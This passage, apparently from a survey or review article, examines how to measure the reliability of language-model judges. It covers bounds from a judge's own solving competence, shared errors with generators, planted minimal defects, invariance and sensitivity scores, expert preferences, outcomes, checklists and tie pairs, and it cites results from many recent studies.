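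Both answers in a pair belong to the same question, so a judge that solves 70% of the questions can share the generator's mistake on at most 30% of them, and its AUC within pairs cannot fall below 0.70. If a judge solves a fraction c of the questions, the model predicts that its accuracy on pairs will lie between c, when all its mistakes match the generator's, and (1 + c)/2, when none do.

The same limits apply to JudgeBench's stricter scoring, because a judge that matches neither answer and declares a tie each time scores exactly c. With the solver scores above as estimates of competence, 11 of the 12 judge scores outside coding fall within the predicted range. For example, GPT-4o scored 75.0% in mathematics, where its predicted range is 58.9% to 79.5%. The exception is Llama's reasoning score, which is below its range. This is a loose test, since the ranges are 16 to 33 points wide.

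All four coding scores fall below the range, probably because a programming problem has no single correct answer to match. A judge that can write a working program must still determine whether someone else's quite different program also works.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence of shared mistakes. Models from several families checked one another's answers on nine sets of questions, from Sudoku to graduate-level science. In one analysis of 12 models, judges accepted more of a generator's incorrect answers when their own written solutions were more similar to the generator's. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept incorrect answers from themselves or from models in their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

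Similarity may partly reflect model strength, because two strong models could write similar solutions and also make mistakes that are hard to catch. Even so, the difference between families is some reason to choose a judge from a different family than the generator.

### Difficulty can pass for judgment

A judge can have a high AUC without reading the answers. Suppose a generator answers easy questions correctly 90% of the time and hard ones 10% of the time, and the test has equal numbers of both. A judge gives every answer to an easy question the same high score and every answer to a hard question the same low score, so it does not distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question. But 90% of the correct answers and only 10% of the incorrect ones are to easy questions, so the judge's AUC is (1 + 0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.90.

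Chen and colleagues avoid this by comparing only answers to the same question, as a paired test does, and then combining the results. If the question itself raises or lowers the judge's scores, it does so equally for both answers, so the effect cancels out. On factual questions, this correction lowered Claude Sonnet's AUC from 0.855 to 0.735.

### How well the model fits

Chen and colleagues recorded a judge's scores but based all decisions on an answer key, so the judge could not affect which answers it saw. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Haiku. They collected 210 answers to research mathematics questions with five options, 360 free-form answers to factual questions, and 198 answers to GPQA Diamond, which has four options. They estimated each judge's competence by having it answer the questions itself, then used the formula to calculate the highest AUC the judge should be able to reach.

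| Questions | Judge | Competence | Predicted maximum | Observed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics | Sonnet | 0.267 | 0.542 | 0.489 |
| Factual | Sonnet | 0.567 | 0.783 | 0.735 |
| Factual | Haiku | 0.633 | 0.817 | 0.634 |
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet | 0.626 | 0.751 | 0.735 |
| GPQA Diamond | Haiku | 0.540 | 0.694 | 0.794 |

The mathematics result is the clearest success. Sonnet's competence was only slightly above the 0.2 that guessing would give, and its scores did not separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

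In the last row, Haiku exceeded the limit by 0.10. Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. The agent answered each GPQA question only once, so both GPQA figures compare answers to different questions, and differences in difficulty may have inflated them. Haiku may also have solved the questions better while grading because it could start from the agent's reasoning. They suggest a competence of 0.66 while grading would be enough to explain the excess, but their formula gives 0.69.

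An upper limit is an easy prediction to satisfy, since a judge that ignores its own solution will also stay below it. On factual questions, Haiku solved more than Sonnet but was clearly worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, so the limit leaves much of the difference between judges unexplained.

Four judges from other companies showed a similar pattern. On mathematics, their competence ranged from 8% to 21% and their AUC from 0.31 to 0.57. On factual questions, the ranges were 33% to 80% and 0.67 to 0.80. An AUC of 0.31 means the judge ranked the incorrect answer higher more than two thirds of the time, although Chen and colleagues describe the mathematics results as near random. Two of the smaller judges also exceeded the formula's limit on factual questions, by about 0.08 and 0.11. These figures again come from comparing answers across questions, so differences in difficulty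 could explain an excess of that size.

The limit also depends on which competence figure is used. Sonnet scored 84.0% on GPQA Diamond if runs that ended without an answer were excluded, but 62.6% if they were counted as wrong. On a similar set of questions that was less likely to be in its training data, it scored 54.7%. With four options, the formula gives limits of 0.89, 0.75 and 0.70 for these three scores. A team that used a published benchmark score as its judge's competence could therefore expect far too much of the judge.

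In a final experiment, Chen and colleagues used different methods to decide which revisions of the agent's instructions to keep. A judge passed their screen if its within-question AUC was reliably above 0.5.

| Questions | Method of deciding | Final score | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Answer key | 0.908 | 0% | 0% |
| Factual | Judge that passed | 0.825 | 0% | 44% |
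| Factual | Judge that failed | 0.842 | 33% | 33% |
| Factual | Random choice | 0.875 | 33% | 50% |
| Mathematics | Answer key | 0.363 | 0% | 0% |
| Mathematics | Judge that failed | 0.238 | 50% | 50% |
| Mathematics | Random choice | 0.350 | 25% | 25% |

The judge that passed never accepted a revision that made the agent worse, but it rejected so many useful ones that the agent finished with a lower score than when revisions were chosen at random. On mathematics, the judge that failed clearly harmed the agent. The differences in final score are uncertain because each method was run only three times on factual questions and twice on mathematics. Still, the judge with an AUC of 0.735 was not a useful substitute for the answer key.

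### What judges do when they check an answer

If judges solve questions privately, their written reasoning should show it. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The judges often wrote their own solution and compared the answer with it. On hard problems, the judge's own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of the cases where it rejected a correct answer. This supports the private-solution model but leaves most of the wrong rejections unexplained.

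The idea that a judge solves each problem independently and compares answers fits less well with how judges treat incorrect answers. Mathematics problems have many possible answers, so such a judge would seldom reach the same wrong answer as the generator. It should therefore reject nearly all incorrect answers, even to problems it cannot solve. But Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the incorrect answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly weak generator, and only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a stronger one. The comparison used problems on which every generator had made mistakes.

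Qwen2.5-72B probably followed Qwen3-32B's written solution and found it convincing, since it is unlikely to have made the same mistake independently 83% of the time. If so, the judge's own answer is not independent, contrary to the assumption that it is. Zhou and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that weak generators make visible errors, such as contradicting themselves, while strong ones make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. Wrong labels may also account for part of the drop, because a strong generator makes fewer real mistakes, so a larger share of its answers labeled incorrect may be correct.

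Solving ability still mattered, but more on some problems than on others. On problems of medium difficulty, judging accuracy rose steadily with solving ability. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at about 65% even as solving ability rose. Guessing would give 50%, and on hard reasoning problems the judges did worse than that.

### Checking a proof without being able to write it

A judge can also find an error by checking each step of a solution. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Hard2Verify* with 80 recent problems from mathematical olympiads and similar competitions. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 together wrote 200 solutions, and mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps. They marked a step wrong if it contained an error or relied on an earlier error.

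Each model then marked the steps in its own solutions. On most problems, it marked a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues infer that checking a solution tends to be easier than producing one.

That comparison is a weak test. If 60% of a model's steps are right, it can mark 60% of them correctly by approving every step. To score higher, it only has to reject more wrong steps than right ones. Many weaker judges approved almost every step. GPT-4.1 accepted 98% of the correct steps and caught only 14% of the incorrect ones, while GPT-5 accepted 94% and caught 79%. The best judges were also roughly the best at solving hard mathematics problems.

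Claude Sonnet 4's results are better evidence that a judge can assess solutions to problems it can't solve. Only 4 of its own 72 solutions were entirely correct. As a judge of all 200 solutions, it rejected 59% of the flawed ones and one of the 42 correct ones. A judge that needed a correct solution of its own could not have done this. But Claude may sometimes have objected to the wrong step. When Pandit and colleagues asked it to find the first error, it identified the right step in only 26% of the flawed solutions.

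These tasks are outside the formula's scope, so none of this contradicts it. Chen and colleagues limit their model to questions with a single answer and exclude cases where the judge can check a step of a supplied proof or test an answer against a known condition. Most of the olympiad problems required a proof, so the judge had no final answer to match.

### Solving a question and still judging it wrongly

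Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, compared models' solving and judging question by question instead of by their averages. The models answered questions from MMLU-Pro, GPQA and MATH (a set of competition mathematics problems), and separately judged pairs of answers to the same questions. On questions they had solved, the models chose the incorrect answer in about 14% to 37% of pairs, depending on the model.

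In one example, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find a point on the graph of y = f(x) and add its coordinates. Substituting gives 7 = 3f(8) + 1, so f(8) = 2, the point is (8, 2), and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B solved this problem correctly. As a judge, however, it criticised the answer that gave 10 and approved one that got a sum of 4 by halving the 4 instead of doubling it.

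These questions fall within Chen and colleagues' model. The failures are consistent with its formula, which gives only an upper limit and uses the judge's competence while grading. But they undermine the usual way of estimating that competence, which is to measure how accurately the judge solves questions alone. Chen and colleagues expect a judge to solve questions at least as well while grading as it does alone, because the answer it is grading can help. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to the opposite effect, in which models solve questions less well when asked to judge. If Sun and colleagues are right, a judge's accuracy when solving alone may overstate its competence while grading.

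Training can reduce the gap between solving and judging. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to solve each question before comparing the answers, and rewarded it both for a correct solution and for a correct verdict. On questions it could solve, its failure rate as a judge fell from 37.3% to 21.1%. Rewarding only the verdict lowered the rate to 30.4%, but rewarding only the solution raised it to 44.5%, so the judge has to learn to use a correct solution as well as produce one.

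The paper's tables also make it possible to calculate something that it does not report, which is how well the judges did on questions they had failed to solve. The share of all pairs judged correctly is an average over solved and unsolved questions, so subtracting the solved part leaves the rest. For the four general-purpose models, the results are:

| Judge | MMLU-Pro, solved / unsolved | MATH, solved / unsolved | GPQA, solved / unsolved |
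|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% / 57% | 66% / 68% | 56% / 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 72% / 50% | 85% / 72% | 53% / 36% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76% / 59% | 75% / 68% | 63% / 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 83% / 60% | 93% / 94% | 76% / 42% |

If a judge's private answer is wrong, it either matches the incorrect answer in the pair or matches neither, in which case the judge has to guess. The private-solution model therefore predicts an accuracy of at most 50% on questions the judge fails to solve. The GPQA results fit this prediction well. Two of the judges scored clearly below 50%, which suggests that they tended to make the same mistakes as the generator.

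The MATH results do not fit the hypothesis that judges choose correctly when they can solve the question and guess otherwise. All four judges were right on at least 68% of the pairs whose questions they had not solved. Some of this could be luck, because a judge that fails a question once might solve it on a second attempt. If the chance of that were 36%, the hypothesis would predict an accuracy of 68%. The 94% accuracy is harder to explain this way because it would require an 88% chance, but it was measured on only about 45 questions. The simplest explanation is that judges can sometimes find a faulty step, or test an answer by substituting it back into the problem, without solving the problem themselves.

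### Questions the judge cannot solve

The two accounts apply to different kinds of question. A judge that lacks the fact a question depends on usually has nothing to check an answer against. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped most in mathematics and logic puzzles and least in questions of fact. *The Future of Facts* (2026) likewise cites an earlier experiment in which checking had no advantage over answering on Natural Questions, a collection of factual queries. The private-solution model fits such questions well. When a judge lacks the relevant knowledge, its verdicts are guesses, or worse than guesses if it shares the generator's misconceptions. A high score on questions it can answer is no reason to trust those verdicts.

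A more capable judge would help, and so would giving the judge the missing information. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), balanced accuracy (the average of a judge's accuracy on sound items and on faulty items) was 0.775 for the worst judge that had the relevant material and 0.587 for the best judge that didn't.

For proofs, calculations and other answers that show their working, a judge may be useful on problems somewhat harder than those it can solve. A specific error that someone can confirm is a good reason to reject an answer. But approval from a judge that could not have solved the problem is weak evidence that the answer is correct, because such judges approve most of what they see. This evidence becomes weaker as generators improve and leave fewer visible mistakes.

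A team can find out which account describes its own judge by having the judge answer every question several times without seeing the pair, then reporting accuracy separately for the questions the judge never solved. Suppose two judges each solve 320 of 400 questions and score 85% on the pairs. One is right on 95% of the solved questions and 45% of the unsolved ones, while the other is right on 85% of both. Only the second has shown any ability to judge what it cannot solve. With 80 unsolved questions, the margin of error on the 45% is about 11 points, small enough to tell these two judges apart.

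The strongest judges solve all but a few questions in a set like JudgeBench, and some of those few may only seem unsolved because the answer key is wrong. Testing such a judge on questions it can't solve requires a harder set, and someone has to check the answer key by hand for each question it never solves.

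## Making ordered pairs when there is no answer key

Essays, research judgements, advice and long-range forecasts have no answer key, and no program can check them. But a researcher can sometimes know that one answer is better than another without knowing how good either is. To make such a pair, the researcher copies an answer and adds a defect to the copy, leaving the rest unchanged. If the defect matters, the original is better than the copy.

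RM-Bench's injected errors work this way, but its annotators could look up whether a statement was false. For an open question, the defects must be ones a reader can recognise without knowing the right answer, such as a conclusion that goes beyond its evidence or a recommendation with its warning removed.

### A summary with its conditions deleted

Suppose a trial tests a sleep app and finds a benefit only among people who used it at least five nights a week. A summary reads: "The app helped participants fall asleep 11 minutes sooner if they used it at least five nights a week." A minimal edit deletes the condition, so the sentence now covers everyone in the trial. The data do not support that broader claim, so the edited summary is worse. We can rank the two summaries without deciding whether the trial was well designed or whether the original summary picked the right findings.

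However, the edit may do no harm. If 95% of the participants used the app that often, the condition hardly matters. If the reader can learn from a later sentence that occasional users saw no benefit, the information isn't lost. If the summary had misreported the condition, deleting it could even improve the summary. In each case, a judge that sees no loss of quality is right, but the test counts it as wrong.

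A judge may also choose the correct version without noticing the overclaim. In the edited version, "These regular users" refers to people the summary has not mentioned, so a judge could reject it for the broken reference alone. Changing the phrase to "Participants" would fix the reference but extend the second finding to everyone, which adds another defect. The edited version is also shorter, so a judge that simply prefers longer answers would get the pair right.

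Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, planted reasoning flaws in 133 published AI papers. A language model extracted each paper's findings and the results behind them, edited the paper so that the results no longer supported one of the findings, and changed the rest of the text to match. Some edits deleted the conditions on a finding, while others turned a correlation into a cause or weakened a result that a conclusion relied on. Three researchers judged 79.4% of a sample of the edits to be minimal, so about a fifth changed something besides the paper's soundness.

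Dycke and Gurevych then compared automatic reviews of the original papers with reviews of the damaged ones, and with reviews of copies that had only harmless changes to spelling, grammar or layout. None of the 12 reviewing systems they tested reacted significantly more to the harmful edits than to the harmless ones in score, tone or attention to soundness. The method could detect a modest reaction, because it detected a simulated reviewer that added one relevant comment and lowered its score. The systems used models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, which are now old, so the result is a poor guide to current reviewers.

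*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a set of generated answers in which a limit on output length silently cut off those from one model. The usual summary statistics cannot reveal such a fault, because a truncated answer looks like a short one, so someone has to read the answers.

### Invariance and sensitivity

Chen and colleagues, who measured how well surface features predict labels, also ran an experiment with minimal edits. Their judges graded whether a scientific sentence claimed more than its evidence supported. Scope edits made a claim cover more cases, for example by changing "some" to "all". Strength edits made a claim firmer without changing which cases it covered, for example by deleting "may". Control edits changed only the presentation.

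A language model wrote each edit, and a model from a different family checked that it kept the facts and changed only the intended property. Three human annotators then read both sentences with the evidence, without knowing which was the original, and said whether either claimed more than the evidence allowed. The AI judges came from a third set of model families.

Chen and colleagues decided in advance to drop any type of edit on which the annotators agreed less than 75% of the time. Average agreement between pairs of annotators was 85.2%. The majority confirmed 246 of the 288 edits meant to cause an overclaim, and 96 of the 190 controls were kept. The three annotators therefore made 1,434 judgements to produce 342 usable items.

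The human judgements were worth the effort. In an earlier version, an edit was kept only if the checking model also confirmed that it widened the claim. The model rejected all 12 strength edits it checked, each time identifying the change but classifying it as unimportant. A set filtered that way would have contained only defects that a model could already detect.

Two types of control that changed a sentence's length failed. The writing model padded sentences with phrases such as "in practice", which add a small claim. A filter for these phrases mostly fixed this, but the annotators still disagreed. One thought that explaining a term more precisely changed what the sentence claimed, while the other two almost never thought so. Chen and colleagues dropped both types, so the experiment does not show whether the judges ignore length.

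They summarise each judge with two numbers:

- Invariance, S, is the share of harmless edits after which the judge's verdict stays the same.
- Sensitivity, R, is the share of harmful edits after which the verdict changes.

A useless judge can get a perfect result on either S or R. One that gives every sentence the same grade has an S of 1 and an R of 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1. R has to exceed 1 − S, the rate at which verdicts change after harmless edits. Otherwise, the judge responds to harmful edits no more than to harmless ones.

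S + R − 1 is 0 for both of the useless judges and 1 for a perfect one, so Chen and colleagues go too far when they argue that no single number can separate a valid judge from a broken one. But the combined number doesn't show whether a judge reacts to too much or too little, and those faults need different remedies.

A judge's S and R also depend on how large a difference in grades counts as a change of verdict. A stricter cut-off raises S and lowers R, so Chen and colleagues chose a cut-off for each judge that kept S at 0.90 or above, then compared the judges' R at those cut-offs.

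| Judge | S | R | R for scope | R for strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
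| Mean | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of harmful ones. They detected edits of scope more often than edits of strength, with a difference in rate of 0.121 (95% interval 0.052 to 0.189). All seven judges showed this pattern, although the difference for Llama 4 Scout was only 0.003.

The types of edit also differ within each group:

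| Edit | Kind | Items | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier | Scope | 31 | 44.5% |
| Extend the claim to a neighbouring domain | Scope | 25 | 44.5% |
| Restate one observation as a standing fact | Scope | 26 | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | Scope | 34 | 29.9% |
| Delete the conditions | Strength | 33 | 37.9% |
| Add an intensifier | Strength | 49 | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge | Strength | 48 | 21.0% |
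| Reorder the clauses | Control | 22 | 8.4% |
| Make the register more formal | Control | 54 | 5.3% |
| Change the formatting | Control | 20 | 2.9% |

Judges noticed deleted conditions more often than they noticed two of the four types of scope edit, so the division into scope and strength explains only part of the pattern. Deletions also changed sentence length by a median of 13%, the most of any harmful edit, which may have made them easier to notice.

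The sensitivity of 0.319 may not hold for AI judges in general. All seven judges are small or inexpensive models. They graded one sentence at a time, whereas the annotators compared two side by side, which is probably easier. The sentences came from four domains, but Chen and colleagues don't give separate results for each. They also claim in their abstract that telling a model to be accurate affects scope and strength in opposite ways, but they had not run that experiment.

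R, as they define it, counts any change of verdict, including one in the wrong direction. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026, not the similarly titled paper by Zheng and colleagues), a model wrote pairs of responses, one meant to satisfy a criterion and one meant to violate it, and a small judge assessed each response separately. Its verdicts differed in the intended direction for 37.7% of the 493 pairs and in the opposite direction for 17.8%. Counting every change would have given a sensitivity of about 0.56, so a team should report the two directions separately.

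*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) combined rewrites that should reverse a verdict with paraphrases that should leave it unchanged before Chen and colleagues ran their experiment, although they say they know of no earlier measurement of sensitivity in judges. Their experiment adds human confirmation of the direction and a comparison at matched invariance.

*MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) offers a tool that runs both kinds of test on a team's own judge without labels. The share of defects a judge detects depends heavily on which model wrote them. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged answers to school mathematics problems, it detected 48.6% of the defects written by Qwen 3.8 Max and 67.6% of those written by Kimi K3. Its accuracy on the unedited answers was about 98% in both runs. Across all the judges, changing the model that wrote the edits shifted the detection rate by an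 average of 7.5 points, but the response to harmless edits by only 0.5.

### Are planted defects too easy to find?

The closest comparison of planted and natural defects comes from a field that has an answer key. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) had 12 models review code for digital circuits. For 42 designs, it included both a bug that a language model had made by accident and one planted by a single change, such as a swapped operator. The models missed 28 of 504 natural bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). Both bugs belonged to the same design, so the design's difficulty cannot explain the difference, whereas difficulty might have explained the difference for the factual errors in RewardBench 2.

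Mahmud's results also show why a test needs the undamaged originals. GPT-4.1 missed 1.8% of the bugs in the main set of 114 designs, and Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 3.5%. A test that contained only faulty designs would rank GPT-4.1 higher. But GPT-4.1 also rejected 58.8% of the correct designs, compared with 1.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

A few working designs mislabeled as faulty can badly distort such results. Mahmud found six pairs in which the supposedly faulty design worked as well as the correct one and had failed its test only because of quirks in the simulator. Before Mahmud removed them, these pairs accounted for half of the bugs that the reviewers appeared to miss.

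Evidence from research papers supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) planted contradictions in 257 AI papers and built a system to review them. The system wrote four reviews of each paper, and more than 70% of the contradictions in the papers' main claims were caught by at least one review. On papers that their own authors had withdrawn, the system found a problem similar to the stated reason in only 26% of cases. But many of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics and physics, while the system was designed for machine learning, and some authors described their errors vaguely.

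The planted contradictions also showed signs of having been inserted. People who read 50 of them thought 34% did not fit the neighbouring sentences. Contradictions are convenient to plant, but a reviewer can find them by comparing passages because the rest of the paper still contains the original claim, whereas a natural error may be consistent throughout.

Making defects look realistic does not solve this problem. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 83.7% of the programs with model-written errors for students' work, and rated those errors as more plausible than students' real errors. But the model mostly produced tidy errors with a single cause, such as a wrong condition, while the students' errors were messier.

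Some planted defects are hard to detect, as the low sensitivity to removed hedges shows. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), by contrast, a majority of judges caught 87% of the faults planted in records of AI agents doing clinical tasks. The detection rate depends on which defects the researchers chose, so a figure such as 87% means little without a list of them. A judge's failure to catch a clear planted defect is more informative than a success, provided that people have confirmed the harm.

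### Other ways to fix the order

Planting defects also limits a test to qualities that a small edit can damage. Changing a few words can't make an original essay unoriginal, and nobody can make a research plan address a less important question without changing the rest of the plan. Other methods cover some of these qualities but have other drawbacks.

| Method | What fixes the order | Main cost | Qualities it leaves out |
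|---|---|---|---|
| Planted defect | A harmful change to one answer | Writing edits and confirming the harm | Originality, choice of question, overall judgement |
| Expert preference | The choice of most experts | Expert time for every pair | Flaws that experts overlook, and matters on which they divide |
| Later outcome | What happened after the forecast or decision | Waiting, and many cases to average out luck | Sound reasoning that had bad luck |
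| Expert checklist | One answer meets more of the requirements | Writing the list and marking the answers | Anything not on the list |
| Equivalent answers | Nothing, since the right verdict is a tie | Almost nothing for copies, much more for other answers | All differences in quality |

#### Expert preference

Experts can compare whole answers, including qualities that nobody has written down. The work is slow, as it was for the mathematicians who marked the proofs in Hard2Verify, and experts on other questions may not agree about what an error is, as experts on proofs do. *RAVEL* (2026) used a less laborious method for creative and other writing. Trained annotators rated texts from 1 to 5, and the researchers then paired the texts and tested how often a judge picked the one people had rated higher. The judge was right on 88% to 92% of pairs with its scoring guide and 72% to 78% without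 it. Its accuracy depended even more on having a high-quality reference text, which most open questions lack.

Experts often disagree about which answer is better. In Dycke and Gurevych's study, the final labels marked 90.2% of the edits as harmful to the paper, but the three researchers' agreement on this point was only 0.20, on a scale where 0 is the level expected from guessing. If they were choosing between yes and no, that means they agreed about 60% of the time. Some disputes concerned small changes, such as adding the word "significant", which can be a statistical claim or just emphasis.

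A majority vote hides this kind of disagreement. Suppose 60% of qualified experts would prefer answer A to answer B. A panel of three would choose A by majority 65% of the time, so two panels would give the pair opposite labels 46% of the time. If 90% of experts preferred A, two panels would disagree only 5% of the time. Keeping only pairs on which the panel is unanimous makes the labels more reliable, but it removes the contested questions on which people may most want a judge's help.

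A better use of a larger panel is to record how the votes divide. A judge that prefers B has probably made a clear mistake if experts favored A by 19 to 1, but not if they favored A by 11 to 9. The split does not show why experts disagree. They may see two equally good answers, or some may have noticed a flaw that the others missed. Asking them for reasons before they see one another's votes helps distinguish these cases.

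#### Outcomes that arrive later

Some answers can be checked later, once a forecast has come true or failed, or an investment has made or lost money. But a single outcome can easily favour the worse answer. Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 90%. The 90% forecast looks better whenever the event happens, so the worse forecast wins 70% of the time.

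Averaging over many questions corrects this. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Over many such events, a forecaster who says 70% averages 0.21 and one who says 90% averages 0.25. Outcomes are therefore much more reliable for ranking forecasters, or large sets of forecasts, than for ordering two answers to one question.

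Investment returns can also mislabel which of two decisions was better. If the better decision earns more in only 55% of cases, 45% of the labels are reversed and a perfect judge scores 55%. It would take about 780 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of telling that judge apart from one that guesses. Pairs from the same few months would not be independent, because a market rise or fall affects many decisions at once. Pairs of recommendations are even harder to label, because a person who follows one never learns what the other would have led to.

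In *ValueBlindBench*, Chang, Zhu and Chen (2026) tried to test judges before returns arrive. They argue that experts cannot supply the missing key, because experts face the same delay and may also reward a polished memo. Instead, they had three judges score 1,000 rationales that AI agents had written for trades and 100 designed as controls. The judges agreed well overall, at 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but only at 0.20 on whether a rationale respected the limits on cash and risk.

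On a five-point scale, the judges gave ordinary rationales an average score of 4.35. They correctly gave low scores to fifty control rationales that were long, confident and wrong, averaging 1.44. But they scored fifty short, correct controls almost as low, averaging 1.54. Chang and colleagues conclude that the judges heavily penalise rationales of fewer than about 60 tokens.

Their other results make that explanation doubtful. Of the ordinary rationales from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 84.4% had fewer than 60 tokens, compared with 2.8% of those from GPT-5.5. Yet the two models' average scores differed by only 0.009 points. If shortness alone lowered scores by 2.8 points, Gemini's average would have been far lower. The short controls must have differed in some other way, perhaps by leaving out topics that the scoring guide requires. They may also have been worse than Chang and colleagues assumed, since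 the team never compared the scores with actual returns or experts' opinions. The control is also a planted difference, so it needs the same checks as any other.

#### Checklists

A checklist replaces the question of which answer is better with several smaller questions. Experts might require medical advice to include the main risk, when to see a doctor, and a question about other medicines. The order is clearest when one answer meets every requirement that the other meets, and at least one more. If each answer meets a requirement that the other misses, someone has to decide which requirement matters more.

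Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, built answers for ten tasks with five requirements each, so that the better answer in each pair met every requirement that the worse one met. When the two answers differed by one requirement, three small judges picked the better one 61%, 94% and 100% of the time. When they differed by five, all three were always right. Researchers can use such pairs to measure how large a difference a judge needs, which they cannot do with a set of pairs that has a single kind of defect.

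Checklists can also draw on rules that already exist. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, wrote yes-or-no items based on the EU AI Act and on guidance from French regulators, then tested four small judges on 49 annotated cases. Their agreement with the annotations ranged from 51.5% to 69.1%, and changing the order of the questions lowered it by as much as 25 points. The sample is small, but the results show that dividing a judgement into simple questions does not make the judges' answers reliable. A response can meet every item and still be bad advice, because no list covers every way a response can fail.

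#### Pairs with no better answer

Exact copies are the answers most certain to be equivalent. If a judge prefers one copy to the other, the preference must come from the copy's position or from chance. Usami and colleagues showed two judges copies of 102 answers under two prompts, and neither judge expressed a preference. Even so, 0 out of 102 is compatible with a true false-preference rate of up to 2.9%. A later run with another model, gpt-oss-120b, produced two false preferences under one of the prompts.

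A judge that calls everything a tie would pass this test. In the same study, a stricter prompt required the judges to choose a winner only if there was a clear difference. With this prompt, Qwen2.5-32B still never preferred one copy to another, but on real pairs its correct choices fell from 168 to 120 out of 204, and its ties rose from 1 to 67. Equivalent pairs are therefore useful only alongside pairs with a known order.

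Testing judges with answers that differ in wording but not in quality is harder, because someone has to establish that the answers are equally good. Usami and colleagues established this for 96 simple programming tasks by running two different programs on every permitted input. Three judges correctly called all of these pairs ties. For ordinary language, Usami and colleagues left out 51 pairs in which both answers were labelled correct, because nobody had confirmed that the two were equally good.

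Translations are a possible compromise. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026), DeepSeek rated 97.5% of comparisons between an answer and its translation as ties, and GPT-4.1 Mini rated 95.6% as ties. But GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy on pairs with a known order fell from 78.8% in English to 72.8% in Chinese. Recognising that two versions mean the same thing is evidently easier than judging equally well in both languages.

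### Different answers that are equally good

Two essays can defend opposite conclusions equally well, and two research plans can have different strengths that balance out, so ranking one above the other would be arbitrary. If the judge may declare a tie, experts first have to confirm that the two answers are equally good, which they may not be able to do. If the judge must choose, picking the same essay whichever is shown first is not necessarily an error, because it may reflect a reasonable taste.

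Usami and colleagues also made 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same checklist requirements. Llama 3.1 8B chose the same position in both orders for 58 pairs, which is plainly a fault. Qwen2.5-14B chose the same text in both orders for 27 pairs. Some of those choices may have been mistakes, but others may have reflected real differences that the checklist didn't cover.

If a judge chooses the longer of two equally good essays in 45 of 50 pairs, or the one that agrees with a particular political view, that pattern is a bias, even though each choice may be defensible. Detecting it requires many pairs that experts consider close in quality, with the suspected feature varied independently of everything else.

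Planted defects can also produce ordered pairs here, if each damaged answer is compared with its own original. Suppose A and B are two good essays, and A′ is a copy of A with its main objection deleted. The judge should prefer A to A′. It need not prefer B to A′, because A may have been so much better than B that even the damaged copy is better. For this reason, Hassell and colleagues do not use planted defects when a judge compares two different answers. If the judge reports probabilities, a weaker check is possible. A judge that gave A a 60% chance of beating B should give A′ a lower chance of beating B, even if that chance is still above 50%.

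## From a test score to a decision about use

A paired test measures a judge under a particular prompt, on one collection of questions with answers from particular generators. Using the score to predict how the judge will do elsewhere assumes little change in the questions, the errors in the wrong answers, the generators, the judge's prompt, and the kind of decision the judge makes.

### What has to stay the same

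A judge's accuracy can vary widely between subjects. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small judges on answers to questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning. The best judges correctly assessed 92% to 97% of the mathematics answers, but only 76% to 80% of the answers to HellaSwag, a set of questions that require common sense. For some judges, the gap between mathematics and general reasoning was nearly 40 percentage points. All the judges could see a reference answer, so accuracy might vary even more without one.

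The best judge can also change with the task. Phi-4 was the most accurate at marking answers right or wrong, but it came ninth at scoring MT-Bench conversations, where its scores correlated at only 0.21 with the reference scores. Two larger models produced those reference scores, so the ranking measures agreement with those models, not with people.

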